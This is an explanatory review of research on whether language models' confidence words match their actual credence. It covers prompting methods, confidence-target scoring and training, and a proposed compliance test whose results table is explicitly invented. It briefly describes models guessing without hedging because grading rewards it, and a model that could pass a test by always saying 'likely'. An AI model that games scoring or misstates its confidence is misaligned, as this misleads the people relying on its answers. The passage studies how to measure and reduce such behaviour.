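Prompting a model takes fewer resources than training it. MetaFaith, a prompting method from 2025, tells a model to reflect on its confidence as it writes its answer. The version Liu and Cohan used also tells the model that it is good at judging its own uncertainty and has privileged access to signals of it. According to Eikema and colleagues, MetaFaith slightly improves the match between a model's confidence and the confidence people would read in its words, but most scores remain modest.

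Liu and Cohan tested whether the prompt also gives a model a more useful scale of its own. They repeated their analysis with four models. Within each set of questions, they measured the spread of the values of a model's confidence words by dividing their standard deviation by their average. This number is small if "likely" and "possibly" go with nearly the same credence.

| Model | Spread, ordinary prompt | Spread, self-monitoring prompt |
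|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The spread shrank for all four models, so a reader could infer less than before about a model's credence from its choice of word. The average error in predicting credence from a word on questions of the same kind also rose slightly for each model.

These findings can both be true. If a model that has been too assertive starts hedging nearly everything, its words will on average match its actual uncertainty more closely. But if it chooses its hedges indiscriminately, they will all indicate about the same level of confidence. This explanation is a guess, since Liu and Cohan didn't test it, but it fits their earlier finding that most models separate hedged from unhedged statements better than they separate one hedge from another. The prompt tells the model that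 it can sense its uncertainty, but doesn't specify what level of confidence each word stands for.

### Confidence targets

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know", and developers train models to do well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Its estimated credence in any of them would be at most a third, yet it stated each one without hedging.

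Their remedy is to add a *confidence target* to the instructions of tests that developers already use. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the target. This reverses Dorst's calculation, since the tester picks the threshold and sets the penalty so that answering gains points on average only when the model's credence is above t. With credence 0.72 about the bridge, the model should answer at a target of 0.5 and decline at 0.75. If another wording raised its credence to 0.80, it should answer at 0.75 too.

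Later work has used such scoring to train models, with mixed results. TruthRL uses a fixed penalty of 1, which sets a single threshold of 0.5. Another method trains a separate model for each penalty. Explicit Risk Thresholding varied the target during training and included it in the prompt, so that one model would learn to follow any target. However, the model behaved much the same whatever the target was.

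*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual training procedure can fail to teach a model to follow a confidence target. The model answers the same question several times, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's spread. Suppose half of the answers are right and half are wrong. At a target of 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After the division, right answers score 1 and wrong answers score −1 at both targets, so the larger penalty at 0.9 has no effect. Without the division, the scores at 0.9 are 5 and −5, and the model can learn that errors matter more there.

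Skipping the division also lets the penalty grow without limit as the target approaches 1, so a few questions with high targets can dominate training. He and colleagues gradually shrink all the rewards for high targets as training goes on. This doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, because it scales gains and losses by the same factor.

With these changes, a model with about four billion parameters learned to follow the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests of mathematics, knowledge and science. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. With three other training methods, the results barely changed as the target rose. He and colleagues say they are the first to successfully train one model to do this.

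The training succeeded more in moving accuracy in the right direction than in reaching the target. A model that met a target of 0.9 would be right at least 90% of the time when it answered, and this one was right about 81% of the time. The accuracy figures don't show whether the model broke the rule. It may have done so by answering questions on which its credence was below 0.9, or it may have kept to the threshold but had credences that were too high, which would be a failure of calibration. He et al. trained and tested only on targets up to 0.9, so the results don't cover the range ICD 203 assigns to "almost certain".

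A target still determines only whether a model answers, not which words it uses. To influence the wording, a test would have to give more points for stronger words when the claim is true. Otherwise the model would score best by always using the weakest word. Suppose "likely" earns 1 point when the claim is true and loses 1.22 when it is false, so it is worth using when the model's credence is above 0.55. If "almost certainly" earns 1.1 and loses 3.12, it scores 0.1 more than "likely" when the claim is true and 1.9 less when it is false, so it is the better choice only when the credence is above 1.9/2.0, or 0.95. A test scored this way would reward a model for keeping to ICD 203's thresholds for both phrases.

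### A test of compliance

None of these studies tests whether a model's credence meets the minimum for each confidence word it uses, but together they supply most of what such a test needs. The tester first publishes a scale. In this example, the minimums for the confidence words come from ICD 203, which has no number for flat assertion. The tester sets that minimum at 0.99, where "almost certain" ends.

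For each question, the tester writes ten equivalent wordings and has people check that they mean the same thing. The model answers each wording once as it normally would, and the tester records the claim and its confidence word. The model then answers the same wording 100 more times, and the estimated credence is the share of those answers that agree with the recorded claim. Whoever judges agreement should see the claims without their hedges, because otherwise a consistently hedged answer would look like a confident one.

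For 20 questions, this would give 200 pairs of words and credences. To keep the arithmetic short, the invented results below use one wording per question. A second list gives the lowest credence across each question's ten wordings, in the same order.

| Phrase | Minimum | Credence for the wording used | Below minimum | Lowest credence over ten wordings | Below minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "it is so" | 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.90 | 2 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.81 | 4 |
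| "almost certainly" | 0.95 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93, 0.72 | 2 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.64 | 3 |
| "very likely" | 0.80 | 0.94, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.76 | 1 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.77, 0.70, 0.69 | 3 |
| "likely" | 0.55 | 0.97, 0.78, 0.72, 0.64, 0.58 | 0 | 0.93, 0.70, 0.64, 0.56, 0.49 | 1 |
| Total | | | 5 of 20 | | 11 of 20 |

Under the occasion rule, which depends only on the credence for the wording used, the model broke the scale five times. For example, it said the bridge "almost certainly" opened before 1930 when its credence was 0.72. Under the lowest rule, the model broke the scale 11 times.

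Some of the five apparent violations may be due to chance. If the model's true credence were exactly 0.95, a sample of 100 answers would give 0.93 or less about 23% of the time. The 0.98 for a flat assertion and the 0.76 for "very likely" could also arise by chance. The flat assertion at 0.90 and the "almost certainly" at 0.72 could not, so there are two clear violations in 20. That sample is too small to show how often the model breaks the scale, since a rate of 2% or 30% could plausibly produce two violations in 20. A few hundred answers would narrow the range enough.

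If the tester counted only violations, a model could pass by calling everything "likely", because its credence would hardly ever fall below 0.55. Its words would then be uninformative, so the tester should also count understatements, such as the "likely" at 0.97, which is above ICD 203's upper limit of 0.80. A further check is to shuffle the 20 phrases at random among the 20 answers. With these figures, credence would fall below the phrase's minimum 8.5 times on average after shuffling, against five times with the phrases the model chose. The model's phrases therefore carry some information about its credence, but less than a reader of the scale would expect.

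The tester should repeat the test with a second estimate of credence, such as the probability the model gives to "true" when shown its own claim, and treat a violation as established only if both estimates agree. The questions should come from several subjects, because Liu and Cohan found that the credence behind a word shifts from one kind of question to another. The tester should also compare the same model's results with no instructions about words, with the scale in its prompt, and after training on the scale with a method like that of Eikema and colleagues. If the model fails without instructions but passes with the scale in its prompt, the developer can fix the problem by publishing the scale and including it in every conversation. If it passes only on the kinds of questions it trained on, the training hasn't given its words fixed thresholds.
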